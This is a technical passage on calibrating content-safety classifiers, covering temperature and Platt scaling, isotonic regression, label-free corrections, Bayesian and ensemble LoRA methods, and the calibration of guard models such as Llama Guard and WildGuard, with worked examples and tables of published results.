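Temperature and Platt scaling both assume that the error has a particular shape. A classifier could instead be well calibrated below 0.5 and overconfident above 0.9. Isotonic regression can handle this because it looks for any function g that never decreases and comes closest to the outcomes:

minimise Σᵢ (yᵢ − g(sᵢ))²

where sᵢ is the raw score and yᵢ is 1 for a harmful message. To solve it, a program sorts the messages by score and merges neighbouring groups wherever the share of harmful messages would otherwise fall. Suppose five messages score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and their outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second and third are out of order, so the program averages them, and the corrected scores are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

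This also shows the method's main weakness. Every new message with a raw score of 0.7 or more would now count as certainly harmful, based on two messages. Each step of the function is the share of labeled messages in that step that are harmful, so its accuracy depends on how many labels the step contains. If the true share is 0.8, a step with 100 labels has a standard error of four percentage points, and ten such steps need 1,000 labels. Since few messages score high when harm is rare, the company may need several thousand labels to estimate the top steps accurately. The steps also create ties, which are a problem for a team that sends its 500 highest-scoring messages to reviewers. That team can keep sorting by the raw score and use the corrected score only as a probability.

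### Estimating a lean without labels

Contextual calibration estimates a model's lean by giving it an input with no content. The company puts "N/A" where the message would go in the judge's prompt and records the probability of "harmful", m. A neutral judge ought to give 0.5. The company then divides each label's probability by its value on the empty input and rescales:

p′ = (p/m) / (p/m + (1 − p)/(1 − m))

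If the judge gives "N/A" a 0.70 chance of being harmful, the correction lowers a message's score from 0.75 to 0.56. But "N/A" looks nothing like a real message, so the judge's bias on it may differ from its bias on ordinary text. Averaging over several empty inputs makes the correction depend less on any one of them.

Batch calibration uses the same formula, but m is the judge's average probability of "harmful" over a batch of real, unlabelled messages. This avoids the artificial input but assumes that the labels are about equally common, which is dangerous for a safety classifier. If 5% of messages are harmful and the judge is perfectly calibrated, m is 0.05, and the formula turns a correct score of 0.20 into 0.83. To correct this, the company would have to estimate the share of harmful messages and add it back in.

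Both methods can only shift scores towards one label or the other, so a judge that is overconfident in both directions stays overconfident. They are most useful for judges that are prompted but not fine-tuned, because fine-tuning on labelled messages already penalises a constant bias towards one label. With a related method, CAPE, developers ask the model the same question with the answer options in different orders and combine the results, which reduces a preference for whichever option comes first. CAPE lowered the average ECE of 12 instruction-tuned models on medical exam questions from 31.9 to 18.0 points in *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

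### Using the untuned model as a reference

Large language models are often better calibrated before instruction tuning than after it. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, use this to fit a temperature without labels. Their method, DACA, runs the untuned and the tuned model on the same unlabelled questions and keeps only those where both choose the same answer. It then chooses T so that the tuned model's probabilities come as close as possible to those of the untuned model:

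minimise −Σᵢ Σₖ pᵢₖ × log qᵢₖ(T)

Here pᵢₖ is the untuned model's probability for answer k to question i, and qᵢₖ(T) is the tuned model's probability after dividing its logits by T. This is the ordinary NLL with the untuned model's probabilities in place of the true labels.

Questions on which the models disagree would ruin the fit. With two labels, the untuned model gives the tuned model's answer a probability below 0.5, but the tuned model gives it more than 0.5 at every temperature T. The tuned model's probability only approaches 0.5 as T rises, so each of these questions pushes T towards infinity.

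On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, DACA reduced the ECE of Gemma-3-12B from 23.7 to 8.6 points, compared with 9.7 for ordinary temperature scaling with labels. DACA did slightly better than temperature scaling on three of the four models and worse on the fourth. But temperature scaling had only a small labelled validation set for each subject, and it performs worst when that set is small, so the result doesn't show that labels are unnecessary.

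*SupportCal* keeps the questions on which the models disagree but gives them less weight, depending on how much the untuned model and other pre-trained models support the tuned model's answer. On the medical questions, this lowered average ECE to 5.1 points, compared with 6.7 for DACA. Calibration was much worse with both methods on tweet sentiment classification, the task closest to content moderation in these experiments. Average ECE there was 16.6 points with DACA and about 15.1 with SupportCal, and the study gives no uncorrected figure for comparison.

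The untuned model also has to be able to do the task, and small models often can't. Alderete and colleagues tested their two models with 400 million weights before training, by comparing the scores of "safe" and "unsafe". Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe prompts) was 51.5% for the encoder and 48.0% for the generative model, about the same as guessing, so copying their confidence would be pointless. A judge with 8 billion weights is a better candidate, but the company should still label a few hundred messages to check the result.

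### Corrections on unfamiliar text

Desai and Durrett (2020) provide the early evidence in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*. They fully fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa-base, fitted a temperature on data from the same source as the training set, and tested it on both data from that source and shifted data. Chen and colleagues later did the same with T5. Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, give comparable figures for Llama-2-7B, which they trained with LoRA to answer school science questions (OpenBookQA). The table shows ECE in points.

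| Study and model | Test data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desai and Durrett, RoBERTa-base | SNLI | 1.93 | 0.84 |
| | MNLI (shifted) | 3.62 | 1.46 |
| | QQP | 2.33 | 0.88 |
| | TwitterPPDB (shifted) | 9.55 | 7.86 |
| | SWAG | 1.76 | 0.76 |
| | HellaSWAG (shifted) | 11.93 | 11.22 |
| Chen and colleagues, T5-base | MNLI | 8.35 | 2.75 |
| | HANS (shifted) | 37.30 | 28.93 |
| | ANLI (shifted) | 54.27 | 44.17 |
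| | Toxic comments | 7.74 | 3.16 |
| | Hate speech (shifted) | 17.23 | 11.13 |
| | Implicit hate (shifted) | 28.83 | 21.38 |
| Lin and colleagues, Llama-2-7B with LoRA | OpenBookQA | 9.8 | 7.2 |
| | ARC-Challenge (shifted) | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| | MMLU law (shifted) | 35.2 | 22.7 |

Temperature scaling removed more than half of the calibration error for both fully fine-tuned models on familiar data. It usually helped on shifted data too, but often left a large error. For example, in toxic-comment detection, a temperature that worked well on the original comments left T5 with a calibration error of 21 points on implicit hate speech, which avoids openly abusive words.

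Desai and Durrett also report the best temperature for each dataset. For RoBERTa it was 1.39 on QQP but 2.79 on TwitterPPDB, and 1.10 on SWAG but 2.77 on HellaSWAG. At a margin of 4, the QQP temperature gives a confidence of 0.95 and the TwitterPPDB temperature gives 0.81, so no single temperature can suit both datasets. BERT's best temperature on SWAG was 0.99, which hardly changes any score, yet its ECE fell from 2.49 to 0.85. The reported temperature may be an average over runs that needed opposite corrections.

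More flexible corrections don't fix miscalibration under distribution shift. For example, *Baszta* (2026), a study of a Polish safety classifier, found that Platt scaling and isotonic regression fitted on familiar data helped very little on text from a different source.

Lin and colleagues' results also show that temperature scaling can't supply information that the margins lack. On the small version of WinoGrande, a two-choice test, it cut the LoRA model's ECE from 30.8 to 12.8 points and its NLL from 2.75 to 0.68, but a model that always gave both answers 50% would have an NLL of 0.69. The scaled model was right 67% of the time, so stating a confidence of 67% in every answer it chose would have given a lower NLL, 0.63. Even after scaling, then, the model's margins were a worse guide to which answers were wrong than using the same confidence for all of them. Accuracy without scaling was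 68%, and since a temperature can't change accuracy, the two sets of results can't come from exactly the same models.

Chen and colleagues trained a second T5 to predict whether the first one's answer was right. On toxic comments, average confidence in wrong answers fell from 82% to 1%. But confidence in right answers also fell, from 96% to 77%, and ECE rose from 7.7 to 19.9 points. A model like this may be useful for finding errors, but its output needs correcting before anyone can read it as a probability.

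### Whether the LoRA difference survives

If LoRA and full fine-tuning differ mainly in the size of their logits, giving each model its own temperature should remove the difference. Very little evidence addresses this directly. He and colleagues deliberately reported uncorrected scores. Lin and colleagues temperature-scaled a LoRA model but had no fully fine-tuned model to compare it with. *How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?* (2025) found that LoRA kept a low ECE over a wide range of temperatures, but it compared LoRA with prompt tuning, on image models. The ECE may also have stayed low just because the logit margins were very large. At a margin of 20, confidence stays above 0.99 for every temperature up to 4.

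He and colleagues used the same model, datasets and splits as Desai and Durrett, so the two studies' results can be compared indirectly. Fully fine-tuned RoBERTa with temperature scaling had a lower ECE than uncorrected LoRA on five of the six test sets, including 0.84 compared with 1.28 on SNLI and 7.86 compared with 8.55 on TwitterPPDB. So on most test sets, LoRA's advantage in He and colleagues' study was no larger than the improvement full fine-tuning gets from fitting a single temperature. LoRA with its own temperature might again have the lower ECE, and the two studies trained their models separately, so we can't tell from this comparison which method is better after correction.

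The exception was HellaSWAG, where uncorrected LoRA had an ECE of 4.38 and scaled full fine-tuning had 11.22. LoRA might lose this lead if it were scaled too. Its ECE on SWAG, the matching familiar dataset, was 5.12. If that came from underconfidence, the temperature needed to correct it would be below 1, which would also raise LoRA's confidence on HellaSWAG, where models already tend to be overconfident.

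On QNLI, by contrast, LoRA could keep part of its advantage after correction. In Trojan and Gebala's results, full fine-tuning gave every answer a confidence near 100% and had a Brier score of 0.145, compared with 0.114 for LoRA. Replacing all of full fine-tuning's confidences with its accuracy would remove its ECE but only lower its Brier score to 0.136. It could match LoRA only if its margins separated right answers from wrong ones, and the published figures don't show whether they do.

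Temperature scaling also leaves every two-class ranking unchanged, so it can't affect the lead that full fine-tuning had in Alderete and colleagues' safety tests. It also can't reduce the variation they found between LoRA runs in the share of harmless prompts flagged at a cut-off of 0.5. Adding an intercept could reduce it, but the company would have to fit a new one after each retraining.

The small differences on familiar data will probably shrink or disappear after scaling, but differences in ranking will remain. The outcome on shifted data is uncertain. He et al. also state that temperature scaling can't fix the near-total confidence of a fully fine-tuned model on text unrelated to its task.

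### Choosing a correction

The most damaging mistake is to fit the correction on the classifier's own training data. In the earlier example, a classifier with a confidence of 0.99 is right on 99% of its training messages but only 90% of new ones. The best temperature on the training messages is 1, so the scores seem to need no correction, but the best temperature on the new messages is about 2.1. If a classifier has memorised all its training labels, the fitted temperature falls to zero and makes the overconfidence worse. According to Mattei and Loureiro, Platt fitted his correction on training data and had to soften the labels to compensate.

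Published descriptions can mislead readers into fitting these corrections on the same data they used for fine-tuning. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) fits temperature scaling and isotonic regression on the "training splits" of its datasets. That is reasonable for public models that haven't learned those labels, but a company that has fine-tuned on its training split can't use that split for calibration too.

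The label counts below are rough guides based on the calculations in this section. The company needs separate labelled messages to test the correction in every case, including the two that need no labels for fitting.

| Held-out labels | Scores available | Lean towards one label | Correction to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Label-token logits or probabilities | Likely, as with a judge that is only prompted | Contextual calibration, or batch calibration if the share of harmful messages is known |
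| None | Logits of the tuned and untuned models | Unlikely | DACA, if the untuned model can do the task |
| Fewer than 200, or fewer than about 20 errors | Logits or unrounded probabilities | Too few labels to tell | Temperature scaling with T kept at 1 or above |
| 200 to 1,000 | Logits or unrounded probabilities | No | Temperature scaling |
| 200 to 1,000, with at least 50 per class | Logits or unrounded probabilities | Yes | Platt scaling |
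| Several thousand, with hundreds of harmful messages | Any numerical score, including stated confidence | Either | Isotonic regression, if it has a lower NLL than Platt scaling on fresh data |
| Any number, but from a different source than future messages | Any | May change with the source | Label a sample of the new messages and refit a temperature or Platt scaling |

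## Training adapters for better calibration

Temperature scaling and similar corrections assign the same corrected probability to two messages with the same logits, even if one resembles hundreds of training messages and the other none. Several methods try to distinguish such messages by using many plausible sets of adapter weights instead of one.

### Why a single fit is too confident

Suppose only three training messages contain a certain slang phrase, and all three are harmful. Training pushes the score for that phrase towards 1, because that minimizes the loss. But three examples are weak evidence. If only 70% of messages with the phrase were harmful, three out of three would still be harmful 34% of the time. Averaging over every possible rate of harm, weighted by how probable it makes the three examples, gives 0.80. With 30 examples, all harmful, the average would be 0.97, so the lowest-loss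 score is most overconfident when there are few examples.

The same thing happens with hundreds of thousands of adapter weights. Many settings of A and B fit a small training set about equally well but disagree about unfamiliar messages, and training returns just one of them. Bayesian methods average the predictions over all settings θ, weighted by their probability given the training data D:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

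Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a language model, so practical methods average over a few settings. Suppose the messaging company trains three adapters on the same data with different random seeds, then scores two new messages.

| Message | Logit differences (harmful minus safe) | Harm scores | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 3.0, 2.8, 3.2 | 0.95, 0.94, 0.96 | 0.95 |
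| Unlike the training data | 3.0, 1.0, −2.0 | 0.95, 0.73, 0.12 | 0.60 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the first adapter alone would send both messages to the reviewer, but the average sends only the first. Changing the first adapter's temperature could not have separated the two messages, because that adapter gives both the same logit difference of 3.0.

The NLL of the averaged prediction is never higher than the average NLL of the individual adapters. If the second message is safe, the three adapters' losses average 1.50, while the averaged score has a loss of 0.92. ECE has no such guarantee, because averaging adapters that are already calibrated lowers confidence but usually not accuracy, so the result can be underconfident. Averaging also doesn't help if all the adapters make the same confident mistake.

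### Ensembles and dropout

The most direct approach is to train an ensemble of LoRA adapters. In *LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023) trained five adapters for LLaMA-13b on each of six multiple-choice datasets. Each adapter is 30 MB and loads in 0.1 seconds, compared with 25 GB and about six seconds for the whole model. The ensemble usually had better accuracy and a lower ECE than a single adapter. Varying either the starting values or the order of training examples made the adapters disagree enough to be useful, and the order mattered more.

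The ensembles did worst where training data were scarcest. On two sets of exam questions with about 400 training examples each, ECE was still 28 and 40 points. On the second, the NLL was 4.04, worse than the 1.39 from giving all four answers the same probability. The adapters had trained for 20 epochs, and they must often have given high probability to the same wrong answers.

Dropout can produce an average with less computation. It sets random inputs to zero during training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this at prediction time and averages several predictions from one adapter, but Wang and colleagues found this only marginally better than a single prediction. LoRA Dropout, a 2024 variant, removes random columns of A and random rows of B, and also averages over several such removals. Zeroing one of the adapter's inputs is the same as removing a column of A, so the weak results for ordinary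 dropout are a reason not to expect too much of LoRA Dropout.

Dropout may improve calibration more in encoders than in decoders. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, found that it lowered ECE by less than two points for Llama-2 7B, but cut it from 8.6 to 1.2 points for RoBERTa-base on CoLA, the grammar test. They suspect the difference comes from RoBERTa's classification head, which has its own dropout layer.

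### Laplace-LoRA

Yang and colleagues mainly wanted to test their own method, Laplace-LoRA, which estimates the range of plausible weights from a single trained adapter. It starts from ordinary LoRA training, which gives a set of weights θ̂. It then measures how sharply the training loss curves around θ̂. In a direction where the loss rises steeply, the data determine the weights well. In a direction where it is nearly flat, many other values would fit just as well. The method describes the plausible weights by a normal distribution centred on θ̂, with covariance

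Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹

Here F is the Fisher information, an estimate of curvature computed from gradients on the training examples. λ sets how strongly the method favours weights near zero before taking the data into account.

For a new message, let J be the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the adapter weights. The uncertainty in the weights gives the logit difference a variance of

v = JᵀΣJ

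The method draws many logit differences from a normal distribution with this variance, centred on the original difference, then converts each to a probability and averages the probabilities. If the original difference is 3, the average is about 0.93 with v = 1 and 0.75 with v = 16.

With two labels, this roughly amounts to dividing the logit difference by √(1 + πv/8), which is 1.2 in the first case and 2.7 in the second. Laplace-LoRA therefore acts like temperature scaling with a different temperature for each message. It can change how messages rank, but with two labels it doesn't change which label is more likely.

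A rank-8 adapter for Llama-2 7B has about 6 million weights, so F would have 36 trillion entries. Yang and colleagues approximated F layer by layer with products of smaller matrices. Calculating this approximation ten times added 2% to 14% to the training time, but a user needs to calculate it only once.

They tested the method on six question-answering tasks with fewer than 10,000 training examples each. In one comparison, they trained on all the examples and chose λ from the training data alone. In the other, they held back a fifth of the examples to choose λ or to fit a temperature. The table gives NLL for the first comparison and ECE, in points, for the second.

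| Task | NLL, LoRA | NLL, three adapters | NLL, Laplace | ECE, LoRA | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, small | 3.15 | 2.46 | 0.60 | 30.8 | 12.8 | 7.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 3.28 | 2.32 | 0.88 | 26.1 | 4.6 | 7.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 1.26 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 8.9 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| WinoGrande, medium | 1.51 | 1.18 | 0.63 | 24.9 | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 9.8 | 7.2 | 3.5 |
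| BoolQ | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 7.4 | 2.5 | 1.9 |

Plain LoRA was badly overconfident on most of these tasks, though long training probably made the overconfidence worse. The NLL figures were measured after 5,000 steps of four examples each, or about 18 passes through ARC-Challenge. Averaging three adapters helped much less than the Laplace method, perhaps because all three had overfitted in similar ways.

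Temperature scaling is a much stronger competitor. It reduced the average ECE from 18.0 to 6.4 points, compared with 4.8 for Laplace-LoRA, and the average NLL from 1.42 to 0.60, compared with 0.57. Temperature scaling fits only a single number, yet it achieved nearly 90% of Laplace-LoRA's improvement in ECE and over 95% of its improvement in NLL.

Temperature scaling and Laplace-LoRA were even closer on RoBERTa-base, which is more like the classifiers that companies use for moderation. Average ECE over five tasks, leaving out one that the model failed to learn, was 14.1 points for plain LoRA, 3.7 with temperature scaling and 3.0 with Laplace-LoRA. The average NLL was 0.47 for both methods.

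### Learning the uncertainty during training

Variational methods train the distribution of weights directly instead of estimating it afterwards. If q is the learned distribution and p(θ) is the prior, the distribution assumed before seeing the data, training maximises

E_q[log p(D | θ)] − KL(q(θ) ‖ p(θ))

The first term is the average fit to the data over weights drawn from q. The second penalises q for moving away from the prior, which keeps the spread of the weights from shrinking to zero.

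BLoB learns a mean and a variance for each entry of A but keeps B as ordinary weights. C-LoRA lets the uncertainty in the weights depend on the input, so it can be higher for an unusual message. Bayesian-LoRA, from Lin and colleagues, uses ideas from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. For each adapter matrix, it draws a random 9 × 9 matrix, expands it to full size with learned projections and adds a little noise. When Lin and colleagues forced the randomness almost to zero, the method behaved like plain LoRA, with an ECE on OpenBookQA of 9.77 points compared with 9.80 for plain LoRA.

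The next table averages results over the same six tasks. Lin and colleagues measured resource use, shown as a multiple of plain LoRA's, with four samples per prediction for BLoB and Bayesian-LoRA. BLoB's accuracy and calibration figures use ten samples, so achieving them takes more resources than the table shows.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Training time | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
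| LoRA | 75.7 | 18.0 | 1.42 | 1 | 1 |
| LoRA with temperature scaling | 75.7 | 6.4 | 0.60 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 76.1 | 4.8 | 0.57 | 1.12 | 4.4 |
| BLoB | 77.6 | 5.1 | 0.53 | 1.11 | 6.3 |
| C-LoRA | 75.3 | 4.9 | 0.58 | not given | not given |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 78.0 | 5.0 | 0.56 | 1.23 | 2.8 |

The four Bayesian methods are within 0.3 points of each other on average ECE, so calibration gives little reason to choose one over another. The three with published memory figures use nearly the same memory in training as plain LoRA, and the fourth probably does too. The main drawback of these methods is that they take longer to make predictions.

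The comparison also isn't quite fair to plain LoRA. Nearly all the baseline figures that Lin and colleagues report are identical to those of Yang and colleagues, who used a learning rate of 0.00005. Bayesian-LoRA used a rate ten times higher and also label smoothing, which limits confidence by itself. Its low ECE of 4.9 points on the small WinoGrande set is misleading, because its NLL there was 0.79, worse than the 0.69 from giving every answer a 50% probability. Some of its errors must have been extremely confident. After the researchers searched for a better learning rate and weight decay, NLL fell to 0.55. On the medium WinoGrande set, a similar search raised ECE from 3.0 to 7.9 points, a bigger change than most of the differences between methods.

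Stronger models may also have less to gain. On Qwen3-14B, plain LoRA already had an ECE of 4.3 points on ARC-Challenge and 5.0 on OpenBookQA. Bayesian-LoRA lowered these to 3.3 and 3.4.

### The Stiefel-manifold method

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Calibrated Adaptation*, argue that the shape of the distribution over the adapter's weights matters. They write the adapter's change as UΣVᵀ, where U and V each have perpendicular columns of length 1, and Σ (here not a covariance) holds the sizes of the changes. Matrices with such columns form a curved surface called the Stiefel manifold. An ordinary normal distribution would spread probability off that surface. Their method fits a normal distribution in the flat space that touches the surface at the trained weights, draws samples there and moves each sample back onto the surface.

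They tested it on RoBERTa-large and several generative models, with five seeds each. The table shows ECE as a fraction, so 0.058 means 5.8 percentage points.

| Model and task | LoRA | Laplace-LoRA | Five adapters | Stiefel method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, MNLI | 0.058 | 0.037 | 0.029 | 0.025 |
| RoBERTa-large, QQP | 0.055 | 0.036 | 0.027 | 0.022 |
| RoBERTa-large, SST-2 | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.013 |
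| Llama-2 7B, RTE | 0.071 | not given | 0.042 | 0.038 |

Here the ensemble beat Laplace-LoRA, whereas Yang and colleagues found the reverse. This ensemble had five adapters instead of three, and each trained for only three passes through the data, so the adapters had less chance to become confident in the same mistakes.

The Stiefel method's lead over the ensemble on RTE means little, because RTE's public validation set has only 277 items. On a set that small, a perfectly calibrated model with 82% accuracy would get an ECE of roughly 0.02 to 0.05 by chance. The paper also has inconsistencies. The abstract reports ECE reductions of 18% to 34% compared with deterministic methods, but the classification results show reductions of 46% to 60% compared with LoRA. One measure of how well the scores identify errors is identical on familiar and shifted data. Without a replication, the results are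 weak evidence for preferring this method to a simple ensemble, especially since it averages ten predictions and the ensemble averages five.

None of these four studies includes full fine-tuning, so they show that LoRA can be overconfident, particularly after long training on little data, but not that it is more overconfident than full fine-tuning. Ensembles and Laplace approximations could also be applied to fully fine-tuned models. For a model with 7 billion weights, an ensemble of five full copies would take about 70 GB at 16-bit precision, so LoRA makes ensembles much more practical. Five full copies of RoBERTa-base take only about 1.25 GB, so a company could reasonably use an ensemble with either method.

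### Behaviour on unfamiliar data

Averaging should help most on shifted data, where plausible adapters disagree. Yang and colleagues tested this by training models on OpenBookQA and evaluating them on two sets of similar science questions and four less similar subjects, such as law and health. Average ECE over the six was 19.2 points for plain LoRA, 14.7 with temperature scaling and 12.9 with Laplace-LoRA. Applying the Laplace method only to the output layer reduced it to 11.3. However, the results for temperature scaling varied a lot between runs, and ECE on the law questions was at least 15 points with every method.

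In the matched figures from Yang and colleagues, temperature scaling reduced ECE only from 12.2 to 9.4 points on ARC-Challenge and from 28.4 to 22.7 on law. It looks much more effective in the figures from Lin and colleagues for the same test sets, but those seem to compare different saved versions of the model before and after scaling.

Shihab and colleagues found the opposite order for two of the methods. When they trained Llama-2 7B on MNLI and tested it on SNLI, ECE was 0.098 for LoRA, 0.072 for Laplace-LoRA, 0.064 for temperature scaling, 0.058 for the ensemble and 0.049 for their own method. Their description suggests that temperature scaling may have used labels from the new data, an advantage a company facing an unexpected shift wouldn't have.

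### Label smoothing and penalties

A developer can also use label smoothing to discourage a single adapter from making extremely confident predictions. With two labels and the common smoothing setting of 0.1, the training targets change from 1 and 0 to 0.95 and 0.05. The loss then increases if the logit difference grows beyond ln 19, or about 2.9.

Label smoothing lowers the model's confidence on every message, including those where its confidence should be high. It pulls the score of a plainly harmless message, which should be 0.001, up towards 0.05. If the company's threshold is 0.048, the classifier could flag nearly everything. A company that uses label smoothing with a low threshold has to correct the scores afterwards.

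Other penalties keep the fine-tuned model close to the pre-trained one. Wang and colleagues tried adding a term to the loss for the KL divergence between the two models' predictions. Like DACA, this makes sense only if the pre-trained model can already do the task, and a new classification head has no earlier predictions to match. The joint training used by He and colleagues avoids this problem because it instead preserves the model's ability to fill in hidden words.

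Wang and colleagues also applied weight decay to B with a coefficient of 100 to 1,000, instead of the usual 0.01. At their learning rate, the strongest setting shrinks B by 5% at every step. Their optimiser normalises gradients to a size of about 1, so at this setting an entry of B can't settle much above 1/1,000. The strong decay prevented the sharp rise in NLL that ensembles alone had not, though it often reduced accuracy. Combining weight decay with an ensemble consistently gave the best NLL. Ensembles helped less when combined with a strong KL penalty or very early stopping, because the adapters stayed too similar for averaging to make much difference.

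### When the extra work pays

A company with several hundred spare labeled examples and stable traffic should start with temperature or Platt scaling. After that, the Bayesian methods lower ECE by only another one or two points on familiar data, and they need several times as much compute per prediction.

The case for these methods is stronger when the company has too few labels to hold any back. Laplace-LoRA doesn't need a held-out set to tune λ, so all the labels can go into training. But in the experiments by Yang and colleagues, Laplace-LoRA trained on all the data had an average NLL of 0.60, and so did temperature scaling with a fifth of the data held back for fitting the temperature and choosing when to stop training. Laplace-LoRA's clearest advantage was on the smallest dataset, WinoGrande with 640 examples, where its NLL was 0.60, compared with 0.68 for temperature scaling. The company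 would still need some labels to test the result.

The other good reason is an expected shift in the data. For a small encoder, an ensemble of three to five adapters is the easiest method to build, because it needs no new training code. Five passes through a model with 125 million weights also take far less compute than one pass through a model with 7 billion. Running the extra adapters only on messages near the threshold would save money, but it would miss cases like the second message in the example, which the first adapter scored at 0.95.

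If running several adapters is too slow, the company can train one model to reproduce their average. Shihab and colleagues did this with their ten-sample method on MNLI. The single model had an ECE of 0.032, compared with 0.027 for the full method and 0.052 for an ordinary adapter of the same design. They trained the single model on the original training examples, but unlabelled messages from live traffic may work better, since the adapters' predictions differ more on messages they weren't trained on. Whether it uses several adapters or the single model, the company should fit any temperature to the final scores, because averaging can leave them overconfident or underconfident.

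## Keeping a threshold valid in deployment

A threshold that worked on test data can fail after release if the messages or the model change. Guard models, which are fine-tuned to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, are the most common small classifiers in AI oversight. They are especially vulnerable to this problem because customers run them on text that the developers never saw.

### How well calibrated guard models are

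*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested the calibration of nine guard models on 12 public datasets, using label-token probabilities. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error on prompts, at 14.4 percentage points, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4. On the prompts from WildGuard's own test set, several guards made most of their predictions with more than 90% confidence. Calibration was generally worse on adversarial prompts.

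A guard's calibration also depended on which model had written the responses. Llama Guard had an ECE of 10.5 points on 69 replies from Llama 2 and 49.4 points on 45 replies from Solar, and chance variation in samples this small can't explain so large a gap. A company that switches its assistant to a new model should therefore recheck its guard's threshold, even if the guard hasn't changed.

Temperature scaling helped only a little when the temperature came from different data. Liu and colleagues fitted it on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and applied it to the other datasets. Average ECE on responses fell for eight of the nine guards, but by no more than 3.3 points. On WildGuard's test prompts, a temperature fitted on 100 examples from the same source reduced Llama Guard's ECE from 28.6 to 19.9 points, while the XSTest temperature reduced it only to 26.0.

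Contextual calibration, which estimates a model's bias from an empty input, reduced average ECE on prompts for five of six guards, by up to 2.9 points, but raised WildGuard's from 14.4 to 24.1. WildGuard gives a blank prompt only a 0.5% chance of being harmful, so the correction turns a harm score of 0.01 into 0.67. Its ECE fell almost to zero on the two datasets where every prompt is harmful, but rose from 33.8 to 58.7 on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where 69% of prompts are harmless. On responses, contextual calibration worsened calibration for seven of the nine guards.

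Newer guards are not clearly better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 guards on seven datasets. The table gives average ECE in points and average NLL for six of the guards.

| Guard | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9 | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8 | 0.48 |
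| Granite Guardian 2B | 25.8 | 0.63 |

Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, both from 2025, had a higher ECE than Llama Guard 3, from 2024. Llama Guard 4's NLL is also far above the 0.69 that a model would get by always answering 50%, so it must have made some wrong predictions with extremely high confidence. These averages can't be compared with the 2024 ones because the testing method alone can make a large difference. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, Llama Guard 3 had an ECE of 13.9 points in the study by Liu and colleagues and 7.1 in this one.

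LLaDA-Guard, the best calibrated of the 13, is a LoRA model. It compares how probable the text is given the label "unsafe" and given the label "safe", rather than predicting a verdict directly, and its developers credit this for the better calibration. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports an ECE of 4.3 points for another LoRA guard, which screens text and images, and 1.5 after temperature scaling. Neither study trained the same guard with full fine-tuning, so they show that a LoRA guard can be well calibrated, but not that LoRA is the reason.

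Na also tested a guard that writes out its reasoning before the verdict. 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1, which leaves almost no room to adjust a threshold. With false alarms limited to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall (the share of harmful items it catches).

### Llama Guard before and after LoRA

One pair of guards looks like a direct test of what LoRA does to calibration. In *AEGIS*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) started from Llama Guard, which was already fine-tuned for moderation, and trained rank-16 LoRA adapters on 11,000 examples. Their annotators had marked some items "Needs Caution", so they trained a defensive version to treat these items as unsafe and a permissive version to treat them as safe. The table gives the average ECE, in points, that Liu and colleagues measured.

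| Guard | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 22.7 |
| Aegis-Guard, defensive | 22.7 | 26.1 |
| Aegis-Guard, permissive | 22.0 | 19.4 |

Both LoRA versions were better calibrated than Llama Guard on prompts, by about six points. But Ghosh and colleagues also changed the training data, the list of harm categories and the prompt, and any of these could have caused the improvement. On responses, changing only how "Needs Caution" items were labelled made a difference of 6.7 points, enough to decide whether the LoRA guard was better or worse than the original. The learning rate was only 0.000001, a fiftieth of the lowest rate suggested earlier for a LoRA search, so the adapters may have changed the model less than the new prompt did. A clean test would be to fully fine-tune Llama Guard on the same 11,000 examples with the same prompt.

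### When harm is rarer than in the test data

Safety datasets usually contain a far higher share of harmful text than real traffic. About half the items in *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), which compares guards with general-purpose models, are harmful by design. Lek and colleagues assume that safe and unsafe text are equally common when they convert LLaDA-Guard's score into a probability. A score that is perfectly calibrated on evenly split data is much too high where harm is rare.

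Bayes' rule gives the correction. Let π be the share of harmful messages in the data used for calibration. For a message with score s,

P(harmful | s) / P(safe | s) = [P(s | harmful) / P(s | safe)] × π / (1 − π)

The term in square brackets says how much more often harmful messages get this score than safe ones. If live traffic has a different harmful share, π′, but harmful and safe messages otherwise look the same as before, that term doesn't change. Therefore

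new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

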